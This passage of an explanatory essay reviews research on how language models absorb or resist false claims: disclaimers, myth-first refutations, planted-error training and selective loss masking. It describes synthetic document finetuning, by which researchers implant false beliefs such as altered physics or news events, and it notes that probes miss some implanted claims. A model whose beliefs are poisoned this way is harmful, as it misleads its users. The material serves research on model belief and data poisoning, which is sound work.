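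The exception in the first experiment came from a question that was closer to a neutral prompt than most of the others. For most measures, the researchers stated a claim and asked how far people agreed with it. A model trained on either order might well pass such a test, since the question contains the claim. For this one, they asked people to estimate the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, which the correction had given as 97 percent. The average estimate was 88.7 percent after the fact-first correction and 76.7 percent after the myth-first one. However, this was a single question, and a similar one about the human share of warming showed no reliable difference.

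In the last experiment, students who had received only corrected myths on a topic later rated true statements about it as less believable than students who had received nothing did. A model trained on many refutations and few ordinary articles about a subject might similarly learn to deny whatever anyone says about it.

### Why a reader is not a gradient step

One explanation for why myth-first corrections work in people is that the reader has both claims in mind at once, notices the conflict and revises the earlier belief. A training step includes no such revision, because predicting "10 percent" still lowers the loss, whatever text follows.

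Theories of human memory also give special weight to what comes first or last. But within a training page, order matters only because it determines which words precede which. Recency can matter between pages, as it did when Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the true statements last.

Participants in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments received each correction once, and in the last experiment they believed the myths more after three weeks than after one. A model, however, may train on the same myth thousands of times and keep its weights unchanged for as long as people use it. So the finding that order hardly matters to people is weak evidence that the same is true of models.

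For a fact-checker who writes for both people and language models, putting the fact first may help the models and does little harm to human readers. Even in the experiment where myth-first corrections worked better, the format explained only about 2 percent of the variation.

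## Does a warning before false text stop a model from learning it?

A warning at the top of a false text does little to stop a model from learning a plausible claim if the rest of the text supports it. This matters for fact-first text, which protects against the myth only if the model's predictions depend on the warning before the myth. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in a large model in *Believe It or Not*, but they designed their texts to spread false claims rather than refute them.

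### How researchers implant a false claim

Slocum and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training a finished model further on many machine-written documents that assert a chosen claim. AI safety researchers use this method to study how a model would behave in situations they cannot stage. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually on one claim at a time.

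The main experiments used 24 claims at four levels of plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its original training data ends.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What contradicts it in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
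| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing |

An *implanted belief* is a claim that a model learns in training and then asserts and uses when questioned. The term describes the model's behaviour, not any inner experience. One of the egregious claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how deeply a model had absorbed it, the researchers asked about baking directly, and also asked for code to run a smart oven and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim. Finally, they used simple classifiers to check whether the model's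 hidden states for the claim resembled those for true statements.

Training without any warning usually implanted the claims. They appeared in the models' answers to indirect tasks and mostly persisted under pressure, though some egregious ones did not. Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements labelled most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter classifier, also trained on other implanted claims, still identified most of the false ones, but it missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

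The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted well whether training would implant it, explaining close to 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. The number of documents also mattered, with belief typically appearing between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

### Adding a disclaimer

A *disclaimer* is a statement, set before or after a text, that its content is false. Slocum and colleagues put theirs at the top of every document, where the causal mask lets the model draw on it for all later predictions. The shortest version described the text as a synthetic document meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version added a summary of the false world and identified which parts were untrue. A third, meant to be hard to overlook, introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

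They also trained models on conversations in which an assistant asserted the claim, with the disclaimer at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's reply. In two other versions, they told the model to pretend that the claim was true.

| Training text | What came before the false claims | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Any of the three disclaimers | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the others |
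| Conversations | A disclaimer in the question or the reply | Lower for egregious claims, no change for the others |
| Documents | An instruction to pretend | None left for egregious claims, a partial reduction for the others |
| Conversations | An instruction to pretend | None left for any grade |

When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimer and labelled the documents false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama rated most of the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those that had one. But after training on the documents, each model rated documents about the claim it was trained on as more realistic than the original Llama had and, for the more plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

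Training a model on descriptions of the method beforehand didn't help either. In one experiment, a model that first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning still learned the claims in the false documents.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that during training, the model either doesn't use its ability to recognise false documents or recognises them and absorbs the content anyway.

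The training loss may explain why recognizing the text as false makes so little difference. After the disclaimer, the document continues just as it would have without one. Knowing that 450°F is wrong does not help a model predict the next sentence, which will recommend 450°F again. A model that took the disclaimer to mean that a correction was coming would have a higher loss than one that ignored it. Training therefore does not push the model to connect "this is false" with anything it later says about cakes. In a real refutation, the text after "a common myth says" does depend on the claim being false.

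This doesn't explain why disclaimers worked better for egregious claims. Perhaps they help only when the model has already learned a strong competing answer. Llama had learned the inverse-square law from many physics texts, so the training had to overcome that knowledge, and the small extra obstacle of a disclaimer could make a difference. It had learned much less that contradicted a false report about a golfer.

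### Why pretending worked

The instruction to pretend was the only addition that kept the model from learning plausible false claims, according to every test. In the conversations, the instruction was part of a system prompt, the text before a conversation that tells a chat model how to behave. The prompt described the false world in full, labelled it false and told the model to "pretend as if these facts are true". When the researchers removed the prompt for testing, the model answered as if it had never learned the claims.

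One proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the model play a role. Training would then adjust whatever the model uses for role-play, not its ordinary, truthful behaviour. A disclaimer labels the text as false but gives the model no role to play, so training would change its ordinary behaviour.

One alternative to the role-play explanation is wrong in its simple form. On this account, if the same words always come before the false text, the model can learn to produce the claim only after those words. But the disclaimers also came before every false text and were absent from the test questions, and the model still learned the plausible claims.

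The standard training recipe provides further evidence that a warning doesn't stop a model from learning false text. Each synthetic document begins with a short tag that never appears before the ordinary web pages, and the researchers exclude the tag from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it. The tag made models less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, but they still asserted it when asked about the subject.

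The rival explanation is stronger if it also accounts for how predictable the false text is. The system prompt stated the claims in full and told the model to go along with them, which a chat model can do without further training. When Slocum and colleagues gave the original Llama a similar instruction, it scored well on open questions and two-option questions about the false claims. The model may therefore have already been able to predict most of the answers in the training conversations, and small prediction errors lead to only small changes in the model's weights.

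The repeated-training calculation for fact-first text shows how much this could matter. It assumes that the false answer has a probability of 0.1 after a neutral prompt and that the overlap between that prompt and the training context is 0.3. It also assumes the starting probabilities in the training context.

| Training context | False answer there before training | After training | False answer after a neutral prompt |
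|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Instruction to pretend | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The model learns to produce the false answer equally well in both training contexts, but it gives that answer outside the training context much less often when the training included an instruction to pretend.

The results for documents fit this account less well. The longest disclaimer also summarised the false claims, which should have made them easier to predict, but it worked no better than the short one on plausible claims. The instruction to pretend, placed at the top of documents along with the same kind of summary, fully prevented belief only in the egregious claims. One possible reason is that the loss covered these summaries, which would have trained the model to write the false claims in them too. Chat training usually excludes the system prompt from the loss. Chat models have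 also had a lot of training in following system prompts and little in following an instruction at the top of a web document.

The two explanations overlap, since playing a role is one way for a false answer to become predictable. A system prompt that presented the false world as fact, without mentioning pretence, would help to separate them. If role-play protects the model, the model should learn the false claims under such a prompt. If predictability protects it, the prompt should prevent that learning about as well as the instruction to pretend does.

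Some of the belief that survived the disclaimers may be shallower than it looks. Slocum and colleagues measured the effect of disclaimers with open questions, two-option questions and a task in which the model compares long descriptions of the true and false worlds. The original Llama could do well on the first two while only pretending to believe the false claims, but it dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its answers. Repeating the scrutiny test on models trained with disclaimers would show how much of their belief is shallow.

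### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Besides explicit disclaimers, a text contains indirect signs of how far to trust it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their finished documents to change these signs. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known ones, another used believable invented names, and a third removed all affiliations. None of these changes affected belief much. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

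This appears to conflict with the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose models relied more on statements with a random tag that had previously appeared with reliable information. In tests where the tags were right 95 percent of the time, models absorbed misleading statements with the reliable tag more than accurate ones with the unreliable tag. When the tags were right only half the time, they had no effect.

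The difference may come from what helped each model predict its training data. For Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models, the tag showed which statements would help predict the answers to questions elsewhere in the data. Nothing in the synthetic documents made it similarly useful for Llama to distinguish a famous university from an invented one. Llama could have learned to treat the two differently during pretraining, but the experiment shows little sign that it did.

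The amount of training also differed greatly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used one statement for each alias and found that the tag had a small effect. With 40,000 documents per claim, a model might absorb the claim almost completely from both credible and doubtful sources, which would hide any small difference in how fast it learned from each. Repeating the credibility and disclaimer experiments with about 2,000 documents, near the point where belief begins to appear, could show whether warnings slow learning.

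Unlike "not", a random tag has no meaning until training gives it one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", and left out the earlier training on question-and-answer pairs. The model absorbed the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements, but only on questions that asked directly whom an alias stood for, not on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where he or she had lived. This small experiment suggests that an ordinary negation can make a model less likely to repeat a false statement when asked directly, without making it less likely to draw inferences from that statement.

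The researchers also tested when the tag takes effect. They used a linear classifier to try to identify the original statement's tag from the model's hidden states while it answered a question about an alias. With the standard word order, the classifier did no better than chance. The tag therefore probably affects how much the model learns from the statement, rather than being stored as a label such as "from an unreliable source" that the model checks when it answers. Consistent with this, the gradients from statements with the reliable tag were more similar to the gradients from the matching questions, even before the model had trained on those statements.

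If refutations work the same way, a warning would make the model learn a myth less strongly, but the model might not remember it as a myth.

One result complicates the idea that the models learned to trust a source. When asked for the name behind an alias, the models did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this result, which did not occur when they combined all the training into a single stage.

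### A frame that recurs across many claims

Slocum and colleagues trained each of their disclaimer models on only one false claim. A model might need to train on many different claims in the same frame before it learns what the frame implies. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides evidence that this kind of learning happens, although the frame it studies presents claims as true.

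They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false claims. Each document came after a tag containing the claim it supported, and the loss covered only the document. To test the model, they put a tag containing a new false claim in the system prompt and asked the model questions. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source.

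| Number of claims in training | Success rate on new claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which makes the test easier. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

Adding more documents about the same claims helped much less than adding new claims. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, the success rate rose from 0.21 with one document per claim to 0.32 with 500. A model seems to learn what a frame means mainly from its use with different claims.

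The frame also changed how the model processed a claim internally. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a hidden state into the words it makes more likely. When the original model received a false claim in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent. After training, these words almost disappeared for false claims in the tag and were about as weak as for a true claim. They also weakened somewhat for claims outside the tag.

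A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, showed the same pattern less clearly. It acted on about 90 percent of the new claims after training on 1,000 or more, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. It had learned to follow the tag more than to treat the tag's contents as its own knowledge.

These experiments suggest that a model could also learn a general refuting frame, because web text contains refutations of thousands of different myths. However, the tag helped the model predict the document that followed, which always supported the claim in the tag. A refuting frame would have to help in the same way, which requires the text after it to differ because the claim is false. This is true of fact-checks but not of Slocum and colleagues' disclaimed documents.

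For refutations, it matters just as much whether the model uses a claim only in the context where it learned it. Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At all three, the model learned to use false claims when the tag was present. At the lowest rate, its belief in those claims without the tag stayed at the untrained model's level, but at the two higher rates it began to assert them without the tag too. Training at a low learning rate can therefore teach a model to use a claim in one context without adopting it everywhere.

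Other training data helped maintain this separation. A model trained on documents alone scored 0.56 on the researchers' measure of leakage without the tag, even at the lowest learning rate, compared with 0.10 for models trained in the usual way on one claim. To prevent leakage, the researchers added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim, and trained the model to answer them as the original model would. Chat examples made up only 5.6 percent of the final mixture.

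I would be cautious about the success at the lowest rate. The main mixture had about 485 documents per claim, while Llama needed 2,000 to 10,000 to learn one. Some claims may have stayed out of the model's ordinary answers because it had trained on too few documents about each one.

### How a real refutation differs

Slocum and colleagues' documents are a severe test of a warning because only a sentence or two labels the text as false, and several hundred tokens then support the claim. The revision step made this support clearer and more consistent, which the researchers found mattered more for implanting belief than realism did. A typical fact-check, by contrast, mentions the myth once or twice and spends the rest of the page explaining why it is wrong. It also gives the true answer, so the model has something else to learn.

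Each model also trained on about 20 million tokens about one claim, far more than is typical. Fifty fact-checks of a new rumour, at 1,000 tokens each, would total 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the smallest amount that typically implanted a belief. Pretraining may repeat some pages, but a handful of repetitions would still leave the total below that amount.

The researchers finetuned a finished chat model on one claim, adjusting a small set of added weights. Pretraining changes the whole network, using text that includes both refutations of many myths and ordinary writing about the same subjects. The model therefore has more opportunity to learn what a warning implies, and other pages can counteract what it wrongly learns from a single refutation. But pretraining might also strengthen the association between the myth and its subject, since the wording of a popular myth recurs on so many pages.

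The disclaimers in these experiments all came before the false text. When a text states the myth first, the warning comes afterward and can affect the model's prediction of the myth only indirectly. If a warning before a claim doesn't stop a model from learning it, there is little reason to expect the same warning to work when placed after the claim.

A famous myth probably resembles the egregious claims more than the plausible ones, because pretraining has already given the model the correct answer many times. Warnings had some effect on the egregious claims. A new rumour is closer to the false news events, where disclaimers made little or no difference. The closest match to a new rumour would be a claim about an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, which nothing in its earlier training contradicts, but the disclaimer experiments did not include such claims.

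## When does a model learn the correction and not the error?

*Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can train on text full of errors and still answer correctly, if the errors vary and the model gives its most likely answer. This is the strongest evidence against the simple argument that a model trained on errors will reproduce them. A popular myth is a harder case because it is the same error every time.

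### Solutions with planted mistakes

Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. In one problem, the model must work out how many backpacks a school has from clues about its film studios and the bags in each. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers from 0 to 22, so the hard part is choosing the order of the steps. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before finding everything it depends on.

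A program writes the solutions, so it can insert this mistake deliberately. Before each step, with a chosen probability (the error rate), it names a quantity that isn't ready to be computed, adds a special "back" marker and then gives a correct step. For instance, a solution starts to define the school's total number of backpacks, breaks off with the marker and defines the number of film studios instead. As in myth-first text, the error comes first, then the label, then the correction.

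All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems. In one set of problems, the training examples needed up to 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. The averages in the table cover this set and three others, including many easy problems that every model solved.

| Error rate | Average accuracy | Average accuracy with the errors masked | Accuracy on the hardest problems of one set |
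|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – | 78.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 81.7% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 94.5% |

More errors in training led to better answers. Masking the errors, which leaves them in the text but doesn't train the model to write them, made almost no difference. If practice at writing errors determined a model's answers, masking should have helped a great deal.

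The models also rarely made the mistakes they had trained on. At an error rate of 0.2, they wrote fewer than 0.3 retries per problem, and at 0.5 they wrote about 2 to 4. Training solutions average $r/(1-r)$ errors per step at error rate $r$, so a 15-step solution would contain about 4 errors at a rate of 0.2 and 15 at 0.5.

### Why scattered errors lose

The models did learn how often errors occur, but the error rate is a total over all the possible wrong steps, each of which is rare. Ye and colleagues give the example of a point in a solution where 2 steps would be right and 8 would be wrong. At an error rate of 0.5, a model that fits the training data perfectly gives each right step a probability of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 and each wrong step 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. Each right step is four times as likely as any single wrong one, even though errors make up half of the total probability.

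In general, with $m$ equally common right steps and $n$ equally common wrong ones, a right step remains the likeliest as long as

$$\frac{1-r}{m} > \frac{r}{n}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r < \frac{n}{m+n}$$

In the example, a wrong step would become the most likely one only if errors exceeded 80 percent. The limit is lower for solutions with few possible wrong steps, which may be why the models still made some errors when the error rate was 0.5.

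This protection depends on how a program turns the model's probabilities into text. Ye and colleagues tested each model in two ways and reported the better result. One was greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. The other was a form of beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the likelier ones. Chat systems often sample instead, with a setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, that replaces each probability $p_k$ with

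$$\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_m p_m^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already most likely. The table compares the example with a question that has one correct answer, with a probability of 40 percent, and one myth, with a probability of 60 percent.

| Temperature | Chance of a right step with 8 scattered errors | Chance of the correct answer against one myth |
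|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors but makes the model more likely to repeat the myth when the myth is already its most likely answer. If the myth has a 60 percent probability, a program that always picks the most likely answer will give the myth every time. With ordinary sampling, 40 percent of the answers would still be correct.

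Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, developed a theory of this effect and tested it on chess. They prove that if every player contributes equally to the data, a model that fits the data perfectly and samples at a temperature of 1 cannot do better on average than the best of those players. At a low temperature it can, because choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a majority vote. They trained models only on games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

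The vote works because weak players usually make different blunders. If most of them made the same blunder in the same position, the vote would select it. Myths can be shared errors of this kind, since people who believe that humans use 10 percent of their brains all give the same number.

### Splitting the myth or splitting the correction

Krestnikov's experiments with false mathematical rules show how much the number of competing errors matters. In one experiment, very small models trained on equal amounts of correct and wrong solutions. When all the wrong solutions followed a single false rule, the model gave a higher probability to the correct solution than to a wrong one in 47 percent of comparisons. When each wrong solution followed one of two false rules at random, the figure rose to 79 percent. The correct solutions' share of the total probability stayed at 48 percent in both cases,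 so the figure rose only because the wrong solutions split the remaining probability between them.

The difference also appeared in the solutions that larger models wrote. Models with 86 million parameters were trained on data in which half the solutions were correct. With greedy decoding, they solved 52.8 percent of test problems when the other half contained random errors and 35.5 percent when it followed a consistent false rule.

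A rumour that has several incompatible versions should therefore be easier to displace than one with a fixed wording. If half of the false reports about a fire blame one person and half blame another, the true account becomes the most likely answer once it makes up just over a third of all the reports.

The same arithmetic can favor the myth. Suppose the myth is always "10 percent", while correct texts say "100 percent", "all" or "nearly all" equally often in the same position. The correct share is split three ways, so the myth becomes the most likely answer once its own share exceeds 25 percent. Fact-checkers could avoid this by giving the same figure each time and varying the sentences around it. Varied sentences also helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models recall a fact when asked about it.

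### What the arithmetic data had and a debunking page lacks

At an error rate of 0.5, half of the steps in the training data go straight to a right answer. A page that opens with the myth always follows "People use only" with "10 percent", so in Ye and colleagues' terms its error rate at that point is 1, far above anything they tested. The model has to learn a competing answer from other texts.

The corrections in the arithmetic data were also unusually easy to learn from. A correct step begins with the same words whether or not an error comes before it, and the contexts differ only by the abandoned step and the marker. Training on correct steps after the marker should therefore carry over well to positions without one, by the same mechanism that carries a myth from one context to another. A correction such as "Scans show activity throughout the brain" is likely to carry over less, because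 it doesn't answer the question of how much of the brain people use in the form that "10 percent" does.

Arithmetic also differs from facts because the problem statement contains everything the model needs to find the right step. A rule for finding that step works on every problem, whereas the planted errors follow no rule that would let the model predict them. A model cannot work out how much of the brain people use from the words "People use only". It has to have memorised the answer, and memorising the myth is just as easy.

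### Recognising an error is easier than avoiding it

Models can often detect errors without having trained on any. Ye and colleagues examined a model trained only on correct solutions. A simple classifier could tell from the model's hidden states, with 99 percent accuracy, whether a given quantity was ready to compute. When the model started on a quantity too early, its hidden states reflected the mistake about 60 percent of the time, right after it had named the quantity. Before that, it had to assess every candidate at once instead of just the one it had named.

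Detecting the mistake at that point helped little. When the researchers had a program use the classifier to go back and regenerate the step, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78 to 80 percent. Pretraining on errors and corrections raised it to about 95 percent. Likewise, a model may detect that the 10 percent claim is false once it is on the page and still be no better at avoiding it.

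The labels also have to be right. Ye and colleagues tried a simpler method of planting errors, which copied a random later step of the solution and marked it as a mistake, even though some of those steps would have been fine at that point. At an error rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for real errors. At 0.5, it fell to 74.6 percent, well below that of the model trained without errors. Masking the planted steps, which keeps the model from practicing writing them, didn't help, so the harm probably came from the marker, which trained the model to reject good steps. Refutations that label true claims as false could do similar damage.

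### Pretraining and finetuning

Developers often finetune a model with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the model's weights and adds to some of the weight matrices a correction made from two much smaller ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a square matrix with 768 rows, as in these models, it has about 590,000 entries. At rank 4, $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, so there are only about 6,000 numbers to train. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

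Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained only on correct solutions and tried to teach it to correct errors by finetuning it on data with an error rate of 0.2. They continued finetuning long enough for learning to level off.

| Training | Average accuracy | With the errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% | – |
| Then low-rank finetuning, rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then low-rank finetuning, rank 256 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
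| Then further training of all the weights | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Errors and corrections from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

Finetuning at rank 4 made the model worse, and most of the damage disappeared when the researchers masked the errors. With such a small update, the model had evidently learned to write mistakes but not to recover from them. Training all the weights did teach it to correct errors, but this took as many tokens as the original pretraining and is better described as more pretraining.

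This suggests that what a model learns from refutations depends on the stage of training. A model that trains on debunking pages throughout pretraining has the capacity and time to learn what a refutation implies. Adding a few hundred such pages later by low-rank finetuning may teach a model the myth and little else. A small update is evidently enough to store a claim, since Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims by training a small set of added weights.

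However, Ye and colleagues' model had never trained on a correction before finetuning, unlike models pretrained on web text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tracked open models through ordinary pretraining and gave them reasoning with deliberate errors. Their ability to recover appeared early and improved steadily. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some of the same ability in every model it tested, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Finetuning such models on refutations may only have to strengthen an ability they already learned in pretraining.

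### Errors and corrections in ordinary language

*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest repetition of the experiment in more natural text. The task is to turn an English question into a database query. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning for about 9,000 training questions as steps in plain language. The researchers then planted errors by inserting a copy of a later step too early and following it with a "back" marker, much like Ye and colleagues' simpler method. They continued pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the result, adjusting all its weights.

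Accuracy rose from 54.7 percent with error-free steps to 58.7 percent at an error rate of 0.2, then fell to 57.6 percent at 0.5, still above the error-free result. Training on errors therefore helped here too, but less than in the arithmetic data. As in that data, the planted errors were scattered over many different steps, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of repeating the same error.

Low-rank finetuning failed here as well. At six ranks from 8 to 256, accuracy ranged from 11.7 to 50.1 percent, always below that of the error-free model. But training the error-free model updated all its weights, and Raczkowska and colleagues report no low-rank finetuning on error-free steps. Some of the shortfall may therefore be because low-rank finetuning is worse at this task in general.

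Attempts to teach trained models to correct their mistakes have had mixed results. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) finetuned three small models on multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They planted errors in a fifth of the solutions, followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the right step, and masked the errors. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

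The finetuned models had mainly learned to catch the planted errors. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94 percent of the planted errors but only 8 percent of those made by a copy trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, the same model recognised 78 percent of the copy's errors and corrected 40 percent. When it failed to correct an error, it sometimes announced the mistake and then repeated the wrong step. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain these failures well, because the program that planted errors could reproduce more than 95 percent of the copy's errors exactly. The researchers suggest that a model may learn one process for computing an answer and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the answer, which is close to the original worry about refutations.

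Two methods that do not rely only on copying a written correction did better. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to recover from their own mistakes. They outperformed models finetuned only on correct answers, and the advantage grew with more data. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct final answer however it gets there. The model had to continue from reasoning that already contained one error. Training on such problems raised its success on them from 20 to 24 percent without lowering its accuracy on ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems alone left its success on the flawed ones at 19 percent. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the value of training a model to backtrack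 depends heavily on the task and the training data.

A model may also have learned to correct itself but do so only when something in the text prompts it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models recovered from an error in their own answer. A version of Qwen3-14B that answers without a separate reasoning stage scored 0.117. When the researchers added the word "Wait" after the error, its score rose to 0.868. A user who asks how much of the brain people use gives no such cue, so a model could have learned the refutation and still answer with the myth.

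A model that predicts a correction well will not necessarily use it. In a pilot experiment, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) replaced a quarter, half or all of a model's usual training updates with training on verified corrections. The more corrections the model trained on, the better it predicted new ones. But all three versions ended up less accurate than the model trained as usual when they had to continue from an error by themselves. A falling loss on "This is a myth" would likewise be weak evidence that a model has stopped answering "10 percent".

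## Can a model read the myth without being trained to write it?

Every token has its own term in the loss, so a training program can leave a myth in the text and drop the terms that reward the model for writing it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method based on this idea, called Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. It worked well on toxic comments and on the names of invented authors. Applied to a debunking page, the method would largely stop the model from learning the myth from that page, but the model would still learn it from advertisements and self-help books.

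### A loss that treats risky tokens differently

A classifier first gives each token $x_i$ a risk label $r_i$, which is 1 if the model should not learn to write the token and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[(1-r_{i+1})\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i) + r_{i+1}\,f(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)\Big]$$

Ordinary tokens keep their usual loss term. For risky tokens, Wang and colleagues try two versions of $f$. The first is *loss masking*, where $f = 0$ and the token adds nothing to the loss. The second is the *unlikelihood loss*, where $f = \log(1-p)$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. The token adds $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss, a penalty that is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. In both versions the token stays in the text, so the model can still use it to predict what follows.

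The table gives the gradient on the logit of "10 percent" after "People use only". As before, a negative number means an upward push.

| Probability of "10 percent" | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.98 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.90 |

The unlikelihood loss changes the model most when it has nearly memorised the myth, which is the reverse of the ordinary loss. But the unlikelihood loss doesn't specify the correct answer. It raises the logits of all the other tokens, especially the most likely ones, so if the next most likely answer is "20 percent", the model moves towards another false figure.

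### The brain page under each loss

Take the page "People use only 10 percent of their brains. This is a myth. Scans show activity throughout the brain." Suppose that the classifier labels the whole first sentence as risky. With masking, the double sum that splits the gradient by position becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_{j \geq i} (1-r_{j+1})\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The words after "only" are "10 percent", which have a label of 1, so the loss term for predicting them disappears. The terms for "of", "their", "brains" and the full stop disappear too. The computation at "only" is still trained, but just by the loss on "This is a myth" and on the sentence about scans. The same is true at every word of the claim. The full stop keeps its own loss term, because the next word is "This". Masking therefore does the opposite of myopic training, which keeps each position's own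 term and removes the later ones.

Masking doesn't fix the probability of "10 percent" in place, because learning to predict the refutation can still change it as a side effect.

The unlikelihood loss keeps the same later terms and adds a penalty at each risky token. If the classifier labels the whole sentence as risky, the largest penalty may fall on a harmless word. For example, the model may give "their" a probability of 0.9 after "People use only 10 percent of". Labelling only the number avoids this.

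The final effect also depends on the other pages. In the earlier example of 100 texts that begin "People use only 10 percent of their brains", 70 refute the claim and 30 endorse it. If the training program changes the loss only in the refutations, a perfect fit gives "10 percent" these probabilities after "People use only":

| Loss on the myth in the 70 refutations | The 100 texts alone | With 25 more pages that begin "People use only the muscles they need" |
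|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.80 |
| Masked | 1 | 0.55 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Masking doesn't change the middle column, because all 30 endorsements still continue with "10 percent". The unlikelihood loss does better, since the sum $-30\log p - 70\log(1-p)$ is lowest at $p = 0.3$. Masking the refutations alone would therefore achieve little for an old myth with many believers. It would help more with a new rumour that appears mostly in fact-checks, because it would remove most of the training that teaches the model to write the rumour.

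### Learning to recognise toxic text

Wang and colleagues first tried the method on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They started from a version saved near the end of pretraining and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of training, replacing some documents with about 212 million tokens from Reddit that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into harmless (97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) and definitely toxic (34 million). The masked model had no loss on the possibly or definitely toxic text. The unlikelihood model had a penalty only on the definitely toxic text, because penalising possibly toxic sentences had slightly damaged the model.

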